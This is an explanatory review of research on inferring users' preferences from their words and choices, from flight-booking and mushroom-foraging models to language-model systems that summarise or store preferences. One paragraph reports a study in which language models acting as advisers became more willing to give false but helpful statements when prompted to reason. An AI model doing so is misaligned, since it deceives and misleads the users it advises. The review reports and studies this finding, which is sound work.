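This is the speaker from the Rational Speech Acts framework, with flights in place of cookies. If the list contains one JetBlue flight, "the JetBlue flight" is a good way to ask for it. If there are two, the listener would have to guess between them, so the speaker is more likely to mention the price or the number of stops instead.

The assistant runs the whole model backward with Bayes' rule:

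P(θ | u, M) ∝ P(u | θ, M) · P(θ)

The posterior after each request becomes the prior for the next. Setting α to 1 gives a version of the earlier approach, in which the words matter only because they identify a flight. Setting it to 0 gives a model that ignores the flights and learns only from what the person says about their tastes.

### When the JetBlue flight is also the dearest

Suppose the only JetBlue flight on the list is also the most expensive, and the user asks for "the JetBlue flight". The assistant considers two explanations, that the user likes JetBlue and that the user likes expensive flights, and gives them equal prior probabilities.

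Either user would want this ticket, and anyone who wants it has the same phrases available for requesting it. Suppose that such a person would say "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.3. P_action is then 0.3 under both explanations. But a person describing their tastes is much more likely to mention JetBlue if they like JetBlue, so suppose that P_reward is 0.4 for the JetBlue fan and 0.05 for the person who likes expensive flights. With α = 0.5, the model averages the two columns:

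| Explanation | P_action | P_reward | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes JetBlue | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Likes expensive flights | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| Odds in favour of JetBlue | 1 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The action alone leaves the assistant undecided, while the wording alone makes it fairly confident. The mixture gives odds of 2 to 1, because the user may have mentioned JetBlue only as an easy way to identify the ticket. The odds depend heavily on α, falling to about 1.1 to 1 when α is 0.9 and rising to about 5 to 1 when it is 0.1.

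The choice of flight is still evidence against preferences that would have led to a different choice. Suppose a third user cares only about low prices, and would also mention JetBlue with probability 0.05 when describing their tastes. The wording alone doesn't distinguish this user from the one who likes expensive flights. But the third user would never have asked for the most expensive ticket, so their P_action is 0 and their total is 0.025, a seventh of the total for the user who likes expensive flights.

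If JetBlue is no longer the most expensive the next month and the user asks for it again, P_action falls to 0 for the explanation that the user likes expensive flights, because such a user would have wanted another ticket. With the other numbers unchanged, the new request favours the JetBlue explanation by 0.35 to 0.025, or 14 to 1, and the combined odds rise to 28 to 1. A model that used only actions would rule out the preference for expensive flights altogether. That would be correct here, but the model would be just as certain if it had misunderstood which flight the user meant.

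The full model gives every user a weight for each feature, so the same user can like both JetBlue and expensive flights. Lin and colleagues point out that someone who asks for an expensive JetBlue flight may still prefer to pay less, other things being equal, like the "loyal" customer who would pay 200 dollars extra for JetBlue. So the assistant should become more confident about the user's carrier preference but remain unsure about their price preference.

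### The flight-booking game

To test the model, Lin and colleagues built a dataset called FLIGHTPREF by pairing up online workers, with one playing a customer and the other an assistant. It contains 2,568 utterances from 813 games.

Each flight has eight features. Four indicate the airline (American, Delta, JetBlue or Southwest), and the others are the price, the number of stops, the length of the longest stop, and how long before a meeting the flight arrives. The customer received a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature, so there are 390,625 possible sets of weights. The assistant could not see the weights.

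In the first round, both players saw three flights and the customer described the one they wanted. In each of the next five rounds, they saw three new flights, and the assistant could either guess the customer's favourite or ask for another description. A correct guess added 25 points, asking for another description subtracted 20, and a wrong guess subtracted 100. Customers therefore had an incentive both to make their immediate choice clear and to teach the assistant something it could use in later rounds.

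The customers' instructions revealed different amounts about their preferences. One wrote "i like the flight that is $64", which identifies a flight but gives almost no information about which one the customer would want from the next list. "anything but american" rules out an airline permanently but may leave two flights to choose from. "jetblue one" could express a preference for the airline or just be a convenient way to identify the flight.

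Lin and colleagues built the listener by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model by current standards, to match utterances to flights. They trained a second model, which supplies P_reward, to match utterances to reward weights. This was harder because many utterances are about a particular ticket, and the weights explain those poorly. So during training they assumed that each utterance describes either the flight or the customer's tastes, and had the model estimate which. Utterances judged more likely to describe tastes then had more influence on what the model learned.

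### How much the wording adds

Lin and colleagues updated the estimate of the weights after every utterance and measured its accuracy on held-out sets of three flights. The table shows the averages over all rounds in the evaluation games.

| Evidence used | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 33.3% |
| Requested flight only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Wording only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
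| The better of the two in each round, chosen with hindsight | 62.9% |

The full model's 59.1% is close to the 60.2% that an assistant would achieve if it knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others. Knowing four would give 64.7%. The full model's result is modest, but it is an average that includes the first round, when the assistant has heard only one sentence.

Using the wording as well as the requested flight raises accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the earlier approach discards something useful. The case for combining the two sources is weaker, because wording alone achieves most of that improvement and adding the flight raises accuracy by only another 1.3 points. The 1.3-point gain is statistically significant overall, but when Lin and colleagues broke the results down by number of utterances, it was significant only after five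 or more.

An instruction's wording and the action it asks for often give information about different features, which is one reason to combine them. In one example from the game, the customer mentioned price and stops. The flight they wanted also suggested that they liked to arrive well before the meeting, which they had not mentioned. The model that used only the flight inferred the preference about arrival time, the model that used only the wording inferred the other two, and the full model inferred all three.

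People also vary in how much they reveal. The wording model had its largest advantage on a long message that began "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" and also covered layovers and arrival times. The action model had its largest advantage on "the cheaper the better". Although this remark states a general preference rather than requesting a particular flight, it covers only one feature, while the flight the customer wanted gives some information about all eight.

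The 62.9% in the last row shows how much a better way of combining the sources could gain. Lin and colleagues calculated it by using, in each round, whichever of the action model and the wording model had the more accurate estimate. A real assistant could not do this because it would not know the true weights. It could try to judge from the utterance, or from the user's habits, whether the user is describing their tastes or only pointing to a ticket. In the researchers' example, "i like the cheap jetblue flight", the customer may like JetBlue in general or may have mentioned it because only one cheap flight was with JetBlue. The full model treats every utterance as equally likely to serve either purpose, so it cannot learn that a particular customer always uses airline names only to identify flights.

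### Why words help early and actions help later

The full model's advantage over the action model was largest after few utterances and generally shrank as the game went on, while its advantage over the wording model generally grew.

A single choice of flight leaves a great deal open. If the customer always asks for their best flight, choosing flight a over flights b and c implies two inequalities:

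θ · φ(a) ≥ θ · φ(b) and θ · φ(a) ≥ θ · φ(c)

Here θ · φ(a) is the weighted sum of flight a's features. Very different weights can satisfy both conditions, as the loyal and lavish customers' did. A sentence can narrow the possibilities much faster. Lin and colleagues observed that people tend to mention the features with the most extreme weights, which are also the most likely to decide future choices. "I never fly American" could by itself decide a large share of later bookings.

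By the fifth round, the same customer has probably mentioned American several times and said little new. But each new list of flights involves different trade-offs. After six rounds, the assistant has twelve inequalities, some of which may concern features the customer has never mentioned. A customer might never think to say how much extra they would pay to avoid a stop, but they reveal something about it whenever they choose between a cheap flight with a stop and a more expensive direct one.

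The model also can't account for repetition, because it treats each utterance as independent of the earlier ones for a given set of weights. In the worked example, the wording gave JetBlue odds of 8 to 1. If the user said the same thing three times, the odds would rise to 512 to 1, although the user may just have a habit of naming the airline. This overconfidence may partly explain why the wording model falls behind in longer games, though Lin and colleagues did not test this.

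How much words and actions each reveal probably depends on the task. With only eight features, a talkative customer can mention most of what matters in one message. Lin and colleagues expect actions to be more useful in complex settings, where people would struggle to put exact trade-offs into words. They also suggest letting users click on the flight they want as well as describe it, so that the assistant knows the action for certain. Their listener identified the right flight only 74% of the time, and its mistakes carried over into the estimates of the weights.

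### What the model of the speaker contributes

A simpler wording model would predict a customer's weights directly from the words, rather than estimate how likely a customer with given weights would be to say them. Lin and colleagues tried two versions of this. One took the trained model and compared its scores across reward functions instead of across utterances, and the other was trained to predict the weights from the start. Their held-out accuracies were 53.6% and 52.7%, compared with 59.1% for the full model.

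The difference comes from what the customer did not say. Suppose a customer can mention either JetBlue or the number of stops. One customer cares a lot about JetBlue and little about stops, so the two remarks have scores of 4 and 1. Another cares a lot about both, so both remarks have a score of 4. "I like JetBlue" has the same score for both customers, so comparing those scores directly gives even odds. But the first customer would say it with probability 4/5, or 0.8, and the second with probability 4/8, or 0.5, because the second had as much reason to mention stops. Comparing across utterances therefore gives odds of 1.6 to 1 that the customer cares little about stops.

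This is the inference from "some" to "not all" applied to preferences. If a user doesn't mention stops, a strong preference about them is less likely but still possible. Other methods draw stronger conclusions about unmentioned features. Sumers and colleagues' pragmatic learner lowers the weights of all the features a teacher leaves out, and Peng and colleagues treat such features as irrelevant to the choice.

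The gaps of 5.5 and 6.4 points probably overstate the effect a little. Lin and colleagues describe the simpler versions as alternatives to the wording model, but compare them with the full model, which also learns from the requested flight. The gaps are 4.2 and 5.1 points when measured against the wording model's 57.8%. Both are still larger than the difference between using wording alone and using both sources.

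The researchers also tried adding more pragmatic reasoning. They modelled a speaker who chooses descriptions by considering what a listener would conclude about their tastes, but found no improvement. They did not expect modelling the speaker more carefully in the action term to help either, since there is little doubt about which of three listed flights a customer means.

### How far the results extend

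The evaluation used the 91 games with the highest scores, about one in nine, because the players had communicated best in those games. The accuracies are therefore likely to be lower for ordinary customers. The selection may also favour the wording model, because players scored well when the assistant could guess correctly without asking for help, which is easier when the customer has described their tastes fully.

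The instructions to the players may have had a similar effect, because they told customers to hope that the assistant would eventually book flights without their help. Someone booking a single trip has less reason to explain themselves, so a realistic α could be well above 0.5, and the wording would then reveal less.

Customers in the game were also assigned random weights, so two in five preferred to pay more. Real travellers seldom do, and a realistic prior would take this into account. Suppose liking JetBlue is nine times as common as liking expensive flights. The request in the worked example would then give odds of 18 to 1 in favour of JetBlue instead of 2 to 1, and most of the confidence would come from the prior. Wording may therefore add less for preferences that most people share, and should be more useful for unusual ones, such as one customer's preference for long stopovers to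 rest or go sightseeing.

Each decision in the game is a single choice among three flights, but many tasks involve a series of actions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) applies similar reasoning to puzzles with doors and keys and to simulated household tasks. The system uses both a person's actions and their instructions to estimate the probability of each goal they might have. A large language model scores how likely the person would be to give those instructions. The system identified people's goals much more accurately than a literal instruction follower or a method that used actions alone. However, it infers the goal of the current task, such as which door someone is trying to reach, not lasting preferences.

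The language models in Lin and colleagues' study are also several generations old. A current model would identify the requested flight more reliably, which should help the action term, and interpret long descriptions better, which should help the wording term. The 2022 figures do not show which term would gain more. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes later tests of language models on a simplified version of the game, but these do not settle the question either, because the assistant observes the user's choice in each round and has no request to interpret.

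In robotics, newer models already use a person's actions to clarify their words, the reverse of what happens in the flight game. In an example from *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person guides a robot arm carrying a mug and says only "Stay away". A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and proposes a fuller command, such as "Stay away from the laptop". It then lists which measurements of the scene matter for that command, and training penalizes the reward model if its output changes when any other measurement changes.

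In simulations with clear commands, Fu and colleagues' method needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well. With vague commands, the language model recovered the intended meaning 76.4% of the time. A program made the vague commands by deleting words from complete ones, and each was about only one object, so they were simpler than much of what the flight customers wrote.

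## When do people give instructions, and when do they describe what they want?

Lin and colleagues' flight model uses the same mixture weight α for every customer to balance requesting a ticket against describing their tastes. In practice, people switch between the two. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues argue that the choice depends on how many decisions the listener will go on to make. A guide standing next to a novice mushroom forager can say which mushroom to take. If the forager will visit other patches alone, it is more useful for the guide to explain what makes a mushroom good.

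Sumers and colleagues measure the forager's autonomy by the horizon, H, which is the number of choices the forager will make after hearing the advice. At H = 1, the guide supervises the only choice, and as H grows, the forager increasingly acts alone.

### How a literal listener uses advice

Each mushroom in the game has a colour and a texture. Green is worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2, while spots add 1, a solid cap adds 0 and stripes subtract 1. The nine kinds range from 3 points for spotted green to −3 for striped blue. A patch contains three different kinds, which makes 84 possible patches. The guide knows all the values, sees the first patch and can give one piece of advice.

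An instruction, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", names one of the nine kinds of mushroom. A literal listener takes that kind if the patch contains one and otherwise picks at random, because the instruction gives no reason why that kind was a good choice.

A description gives the value of one feature, such as "spotted is +1". The literal listener rules out every reward function that makes the statement false. It treats the other features as equally likely to have any value from −2 to 2, so they average out to zero. A spotted mushroom then looks worth 1 point and any other mushroom 0. The listener chooses using the Boltzmann formula with a rationality parameter of 3, so it sometimes picks a mushroom it values less. The description helps in any patch that has both spotted and unspotted mushrooms, including kinds the guide has never pointed at.

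### Advice for one choice and advice for many

The guide in Sumers and colleagues' model favours the utterance u that earns a literal listener the most per choice:

U(u | w, s, H) = (1/H) · U_present(u | w, s) + (1 − 1/H) · U_future(u | w)

Here w is the set of feature values and s is the patch in view. U_present is the reward the listener can expect in that patch, and U_future is its average expected reward over all the patches it might visit later. At H = 1 only U_present counts, and at H = 4 U_present has a weight of one quarter and U_future three quarters.

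Suppose the first patch contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). The instruction to take the spotted red mushroom earns 1 point now. That kind appears in a third of later patches, and in the rest the listener picks at random among the other kinds, which are worth −1/8 on average. The future reward is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1/8), or 0.25. The same kind of calculation gives the other rows of this table, which leaves out false statements for now.

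| Advice | Future reward | H = 1 (present reward) | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.96 | 0.50 | **0.73** | **0.84** | 0.91 |
| "Green is +2" | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 | **1.08** |

When the forager has only one choice to make, the instruction is best. With two, the guide should warn them about blue, which steers them away from the worst mushroom here and many bad ones later. From H = 5, the best advice is about green, even though this patch has no green mushrooms, so the forager will have to guess here. Sumers and colleagues' own simulation goes through the same three stages.

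The advantage of instructions also depends on how many options there are. With three mushrooms, a description can often single out the best one, so it does nearly as well as an instruction even at H = 1. With more mushrooms that is harder to do, but an instruction can still name the best one. People choosing from a long list of flights may therefore have more reason to name the one they want than players choosing among three mushrooms.

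### Inferring the horizon from the form of the advice

To work backward from the advice to the feature values, a pragmatic listener needs to know how far ahead the guide was thinking, which people seldom say. Sumers and colleagues' solution is to consider every horizon and every reward function together, then add up over the horizons:

P(w | s, u) ∝ Σ P(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

The sum runs over the possible values of H. The term P(u | w, s, H) is the speaker model, which applies the Boltzmann formula to the utility U above.

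Suppose the forager hears "take the spotted red mushroom." Spotted red may be one of the best kinds anywhere, or it may just be the best of these three. In this made-up example, a guide thinking only of this patch would give the instruction equally often in both cases, but one thinking four choices ahead would rarely give it unless spotted red mushrooms were good in general.

| Guide's horizon | One of the best kinds | Only the best here | Odds |
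|---|---|---|---|
| H = 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 to 1 |
| H = 4 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 to 1 |
| Unknown (both equally likely) | 0.45 | 0.31 | 1.5 to 1 |

A listener that assumes H = 4 becomes almost certain that spotted red mushrooms are good everywhere. A listener that doesn't assume a particular horizon infers that an instruction probably came from someone thinking only about this patch (the probability of H = 1 is now 0.79), so it generalises very little. A description such as "Spotted is +1" is more typical of a guide who is thinking ahead, so the listener can expect spots to be valuable in other patches too. As in the flight game, the listener also infers that unmentioned features probably matter less.

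In an earlier version of the work, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) used simulations to show why the horizon matters. When the guide considered only the present patch but the listener assumed a longer horizon, the listener overgeneralised and did worse than a literal listener. A listener that inferred the guide's horizon avoided this.

### What 99 guides chose to say

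To test the model on people, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 online participants and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each participant acted as a guide and advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 utterances in total. Guides could see a tourist's first patch and knew whether the tourist would then visit zero, one or three more patches alone (horizons of 1, 2 and 4). They built their advice from drop-down menus and never saw what the tourists did with it.

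Participants mostly gave instructions at H = 1 and descriptions at the longer horizons, as the model predicts. The shift was large between horizons of 1 and 2 (p < 0.001) and much smaller between 2 and 4 (p = 0.04). Individuals varied a great deal, but 93 of the 99 used both forms. This is good evidence that people adjust to the listener's autonomy, at least when an experiment draws their attention to it. Participants read during training that they should consider the itinerary and that an instruction would be useless in a patch without the named mushroom, but someone typing to an assistant may not think about either.

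Sumers and colleagues then gave the participants' advice to several simulated listeners. The table shows the average reward per choice over all 84 patches, where picking at random would earn 0 and always picking the best mushroom would earn 1.75. It also shows regret, the total reward a learner loses over 25 choices compared with always choosing the best mushroom.

| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 choices |
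|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | **9.42** |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | **0.94** | 9.55 |

All the pragmatic listeners beat the literal one. Of the two with a fixed horizon, the one that assumed H = 4 did better, even though about a third of the tourists made only one choice. Earlier research had suggested that it is safer to assume people are not trying to teach, but here the more cautious assumption did more harm by missing information than the bolder one did by leading to wrong inferences.

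The regret figures are for a learner that also learned from experience. Advice influenced its initial estimates of the feature values, which it updated after each choice using a slightly noisy reward. One piece of advice, interpreted by the listener that infers the horizon, cut regret by about a fifth. Most of that reduction came from having advice at all, since the literal listener cut regret by 1.91 points and inferring the horizon cut it by only another 0.68. Sumers and colleagues describe their settings as arbitrary, and advice would help more where learning from experience is slower.

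The literal learner did well early on because instructions directed its first choices, but it stopped improving because it kept following them. People named something other than the best kind of mushroom in 57% of their instructions. A guide might say "take the solid green mushroom" because the first patch has no spotted green one. The literal learner then keeps taking solid green mushrooms, even after inferring that spotted green ones are probably worth more.

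### Why inferring the horizon beat knowing it

The listener that knew the true horizon did slightly worse on future reward than the one that had to infer it, by 0.011 points (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.017), although in theory it should do at least as well. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to participants not following the theory perfectly, even though the experiment set the horizon. For example, some participants gave a general description to a tourist who was visiting only one patch. A listener that assumes H = 1 treats this as advice about three mushrooms, while one that infers the horizon can infer that the guide was probably thinking more broadly.

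The horizon in the speaker model should therefore represent how far ahead the speaker is thinking, which may differ from the number of decisions in the task. Even if a flight assistant will book twelve trips for a customer this year, the customer may not have had all twelve in mind when asking for JetBlue.

The difference is too small to recommend hiding the true horizon from a listener. It also depends on how rational the speaker is assumed to be. When that parameter was 1 instead of 3, the listener that knew the horizon did better (0.87 against 0.85). The listener that knew the horizon also had lower regret in the main comparison (p = 0.03), which Sumers and colleagues attribute to the extra uncertainty in the other listener's estimates. The more useful result is that a listener loses very little by inferring the horizon, because a real assistant will usually have to infer it.

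### Why people didn't exaggerate

The speaker model does not favor true statements over false ones. In the example patch, the false statement "spotted is +2" would earn the forager 0.99 points, compared with 0.77 for the true "spotted is +1". This is because the literal listener's choices are slightly random, and exaggerating makes it less likely to choose a worse option.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, had already found this in simulations of a similar game. A speaker that tried to maximise the listener's reward in one set of three objects told the truth only 36% of the time. Its listener earned more than twice as much in that set as one who heard random true statements (1.28 against 0.54), but slightly less across all sets (0.52 against 0.54). When the speaker considered all nine objects, it still told the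 truth only 53% of the time, but the listener's reward across all sets rose to 0.95.

The human guides almost always told the truth, even when exaggerating would have earned more. The screening may have strengthened this pattern slightly, because it removed people who repeatedly gave false values in the attention checks. But those checks offered only −1 and +1, so nobody failed them by exaggerating.

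The descriptions were more truthful than the pragmatic listener's model of the speaker predicted. That model allowed for false values, so after "spotted is +1", the listener still assigned +2 a fairly high probability. Compared with literal interpretation, inferring the horizon and reward raised future reward by 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions but lowered it by 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. Based on these averages, a listener that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have earned about 0.98, more than any listener in the table.

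A better speaker model would include a preference for telling the truth. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, developed one and tested it in two further experiments. Leaving aside the effort of producing an utterance, the speaker's utility is:

U = λ · U_useful + (1 − λ) · U_true

U_useful is the listener's expected reward, and U_true is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. People weighed both, and when the two conflicted, they traded them off gradually instead of always putting one first. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, which documents a code version of the model, gives a fitted λ of 0.55 for participants who chose freely among 30 statements and had not been steered toward truth or usefulness. With that value, the true statement about spots scores 0.88 in the example patch and the exaggeration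 scores 0.09. The exaggeration scores higher only if λ is above about 0.90.

So a listener can interpret descriptions more literally than the 2022 model did, but should still allow for statements that are false but useful. A customer who says "I never fly American" may have flown with them last year, and may be exaggerating a mild dislike so that the assistant avoids the airline this time.

Researchers who test these methods on language models instead of people should check that the models make the same trade-off. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, put seven models in the role of the mushroom guide. Asking the models to reason before answering made most of them more likely to make false statements, and far more of the false statements were helpful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models in the test,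 stayed truthful throughout. The models are now old, but the study shows that a simulated speaker's honesty can change with the prompt. A listener tuned to such a speaker could learn to distrust people who mean what they say.

### One-off requests and standing ones

An assistant must also decide how far to generalise when someone corrects it. "Clean temporary files before finishing" could apply to one task, one project or all future work. *RLVF* (2024) found that language models trained on verbal feedback also applied it to prompts where it was irrelevant, much like the listener that assumes too long a horizon.

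*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system for coding agents, in which a language model reads each correction and explicitly decides whether it should persist and where it applies. The system does not store instructions specific to one task, and it leaves a correction inactive if its scope is unclear. In tests with simulated users, agents using the system violated fewer of the users' preferences than agents using any of the four alternatives, in all six combinations of model and benchmark.

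That result covers the whole system, which also checks the agent's work against the stored rules. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues found that agents followed 55.0% of the applicable preferences when they saw all the stored rules and 54.0% when they saw only the relevant ones. Adding explicit conditions and checks raised the rate to 70.1%. So showing agents only the relevant rules was not enough to make them follow those rules, though the test did not measure how often agents applied irrelevant ones.

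Scope in these systems also depends on more than the number of future choices. The mushroom model draws every later patch from the same 84, so a preference that holds in one holds in all of them. *PairPref* (2026) tests assistants on pairs of cases with the same request and remembered preference but different situations, where the preference should guide the answer in only one case. A long horizon can't represent this, because a user may want a preference remembered for years but not applied when choosing a gift for someone else.

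## How do systems built on language models learn one user's preferences from conversation?

The regression on sentiment and the flight model both store preferences as one weight per feature on a fixed list. Users of a general assistant have many preferences that no such list covers, such as wanting to see a derivation before the intuition. Systems built on language models can store preferences in other forms, including a written summary, the conversation itself, a set of rules, or a direction in the model's internal activity. The form affects how well the system can apply the preference, whether the user can check it, and whether another model can use it.

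### Summaries for a reward model

A language model can easily summarise a user's past conversations, but the summary may leave out what matters. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which half the users preferred to talk about cats and half about dogs. An untrained summariser sometimes wrote that the user liked short, factual answers without mentioning the animal. The paper's method, PLUS, trains the summariser to write whatever helps a reward model predict the user's choices.

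The reward model reads the summary z along with each response, so the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z))

The summariser's reward is the logarithm of this probability if the user preferred A. If a summary that mentions cats leads the reward model to score A two points above B, the probability is 0.88 and the reward is −0.13. If a summary about short answers leaves the two scores equal, the probability is 0.5 and the reward is −0.69. Reinforcement learning then makes summaries like the first one more likely. Training alternates between the summariser and the reward model, so the reward model also gets better at using the summaries.

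The table shows how often a small reward model predicted the preferred response in two tests with constructed users. Each user valued either helpfulness or honesty in the first test, and some subset of four qualities in the second.

| Information about the user | Helpfulness or honesty | Subset of four qualities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| Past conversations in full | 59.6% | 57.2% |
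| Summary from an untrained model | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| Summary from PLUS | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| The user's true preference | 69.1% | 70.6% |

The trained summaries were as useful as a statement of the true preference in the first test, but closed only about half the gap in the second. GPT-4o, a stronger summariser without this training, gave only 59.3% accuracy in the first test, even with a larger reward model. Training the summariser against a frozen reward model also failed. PLUS does not need labelled comparisons from the user, and its accuracy in the first test was 68.3% when it saw only ordinary past conversations.

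Real users were much harder to predict. PRISM is a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. On new conversations with people from the training data, PLUS reached 62.9% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for a reward model that treated everyone alike. PLUS and the other personalised reward models did poorly on people outside the training data.

The summaries still seemed useful for those new people. When Nam and colleagues gave the summaries to GPT-4o, its personalised responses beat its default ones 72% of the time. But another reward model scored the responses, with access to the users' answers to a survey about what they wanted from an assistant. The result therefore shows that the summaries matched what users said they wanted, which is weaker evidence than their own choices between the responses would have been.

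### Summaries for a response generator

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, leave out the reward model and train summaries to improve responses directly. Their summariser writes eight summaries of the same user. For each one, the system measures how far reading it shifts a response generator toward the response the user preferred, y⁺, and away from the one they rejected, y⁻:

m(z) = log [π(y⁺ | x, z) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x, z) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

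reward(z) = log σ(β · m(z))

Here π(y | x, z) is the probability that the generator gives response y to prompt x when given the summary z, and π₀ is the probability without it. β sets how strongly this shift in probability affects the reward. A summary that doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one has m = log 4, or about 1.39. Training favours summaries that score above the average of their group of eight. It also penalises the summariser for drifting too far from its original way of writing, which helps keep the summaries readable. The generator stays frozen at this stage.

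One of the tests, ELIX, asks for scientific explanations suited to readers at five levels of education. The user's raw history took up about 3,175 tokens (words or parts of words), a summary by the untrained model 536, and a summary by the trained model 53, although nothing in the training rewarded brevity. GPT-4o judged the responses using a description of each simulated user. Responses written with the trained model's summary beat unpersonalised ones 63.8% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the raw history and 47.4% for the untrained model's summary. Telling the untrained model to be brief barely changed its win rate (47.5%), so the improvement came from what the summaries contained.

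Plain-language summaries can also work with models that played no part in the training. When Chen and colleagues gave theirs to eight such models, the win rate on ELIX averaged 70.8%. But in a role-playing test the average was only 52.6%, and with Claude 4 Sonnet it was 37.6%, which is worse than no personalisation. In that test, the system saw only eight comparisons per user, on unrelated topics, and the summaries contained little beyond the user's general interests.

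When the researchers alternated between training POPI's summariser and its generator, as PLUS does with its summariser and reward model, the summaries grew to about 2,048 tokens. Their win rate with the original generator was 17.0%, compared with 52.5% for summaries trained against a frozen generator. Joint training does not always make summaries work less well with other models, since those from PLUS worked with GPT-4o. PLUS may need joint training because a reward model has to learn how to use a summary, whereas POPI's generator could already follow written descriptions. But with a frozen generator, the summariser may learn to omit details that a trained generator could have used. In one test on forum discussions, a generator trained on the users' raw information reached 74.6% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for one trained on POPI's summaries.

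Both methods assume that a user's preferences are stable enough for one summary to work for every request. Chen and colleagues found that writing a new summary for each prompt raised the win rate on ELIX only to 66.4%. But ELIX is an easy case for a single summary, because a reader's level of education matters for nearly every explanation.

### The conversation as the reward function

A summary also presupposes that the user has a settled preference. Psychologists have long argued that people facing an unfamiliar question often form their preferences while answering it. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that helps people form preferences through conversation, then uses the whole conversation as the reward function. A language model scores new behaviour by reading the conversation and a description of the behaviour,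 then predicting whether the user would approve. The researchers call this a verbal reward model.

In the first of two studies, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for an agent that picks apples in a shared orchard. Each participant explained their judgments of a few varied examples. The language model guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others they might consider. Participants responded to these ideas and could revise their earlier answers. The system then asked about the example with the greatest uncertainty:

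U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

If the model's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, U is 0.2. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.9, so the second example is better to ask about.

The verbal reward models reached 68% balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50%), compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue (p = 0.002). In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and the reflective version reached 65% accuracy, compared with 53% without the dialogue (p = 0.05). Both studies used GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably make better use of the same conversations.

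Whether conversation was more efficient than labeling depended on the study. In the orchard study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's labels scored 59%, well below the verbal reward model, which had seen only four examples. But in the car study, the same kind of network reached 79%, and labels gave better predictions than conversation. They also took less time, since participants spent 12 minutes labeling 50 dilemmas and about 18 minutes on the conversation.

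The system also influenced the preferences it was meant to learn. Seven of the 21 orchard participants went back to revise their answers, and several said in interviews that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, but it makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret because participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation. If the system suggested that picking up rubbish is respectful and the participant adopted the idea, the conversation would predict their later labels better. The studies can't show whether participants discovered what they valued or went along with a suggestion.

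### Rules that feedback can revise

A language model given a stored conversation has to work out the user's preferences again for every decision. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, which turns the conversation into a short list of rules. CLIPR starts with sample requests, such as one for a drink to go with a sandwich, and the options for each. A language model looks for differences between the options that the user hasn't yet discussed, such as temperature or sweetness, and asks about them. It then writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold."

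After each decision, the user accepts it or names the option they wanted. CLIPR does not rewrite its rules after every mistake, since a single correction may be ambiguous. Once it has some history to compare with, it considers a change only when accuracy drops unusually far:

average accuracy − latest accuracy > α · (standard deviation of past accuracy)

The researchers set α to 1.5 in most tests, so if accuracy has averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, the system investigates when accuracy on a batch of decisions falls below 68%. The language model may then ask the user a question and propose new rules. CLIPR adopts the new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on decisions the user has already judged. When a simulated user gave deliberately misleading answers, this check blocked most of the bad revisions but improved accuracy only slightly.

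Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with GATE, an earlier system that asks similar questions but makes decisions from the raw conversation. Averaged over four language models, CLIPR chose the preferred option 83.3% of the time in a kitchen test, compared with 64.0% for GATE. It also did better at tidying a house (47.8% against 33.8%) and fetching objects (67.1% against 60.3%). The researchers attribute the improvement to CLIPR's explicit rules. But CLIPR also received feedback on its decisions and GATE did not, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

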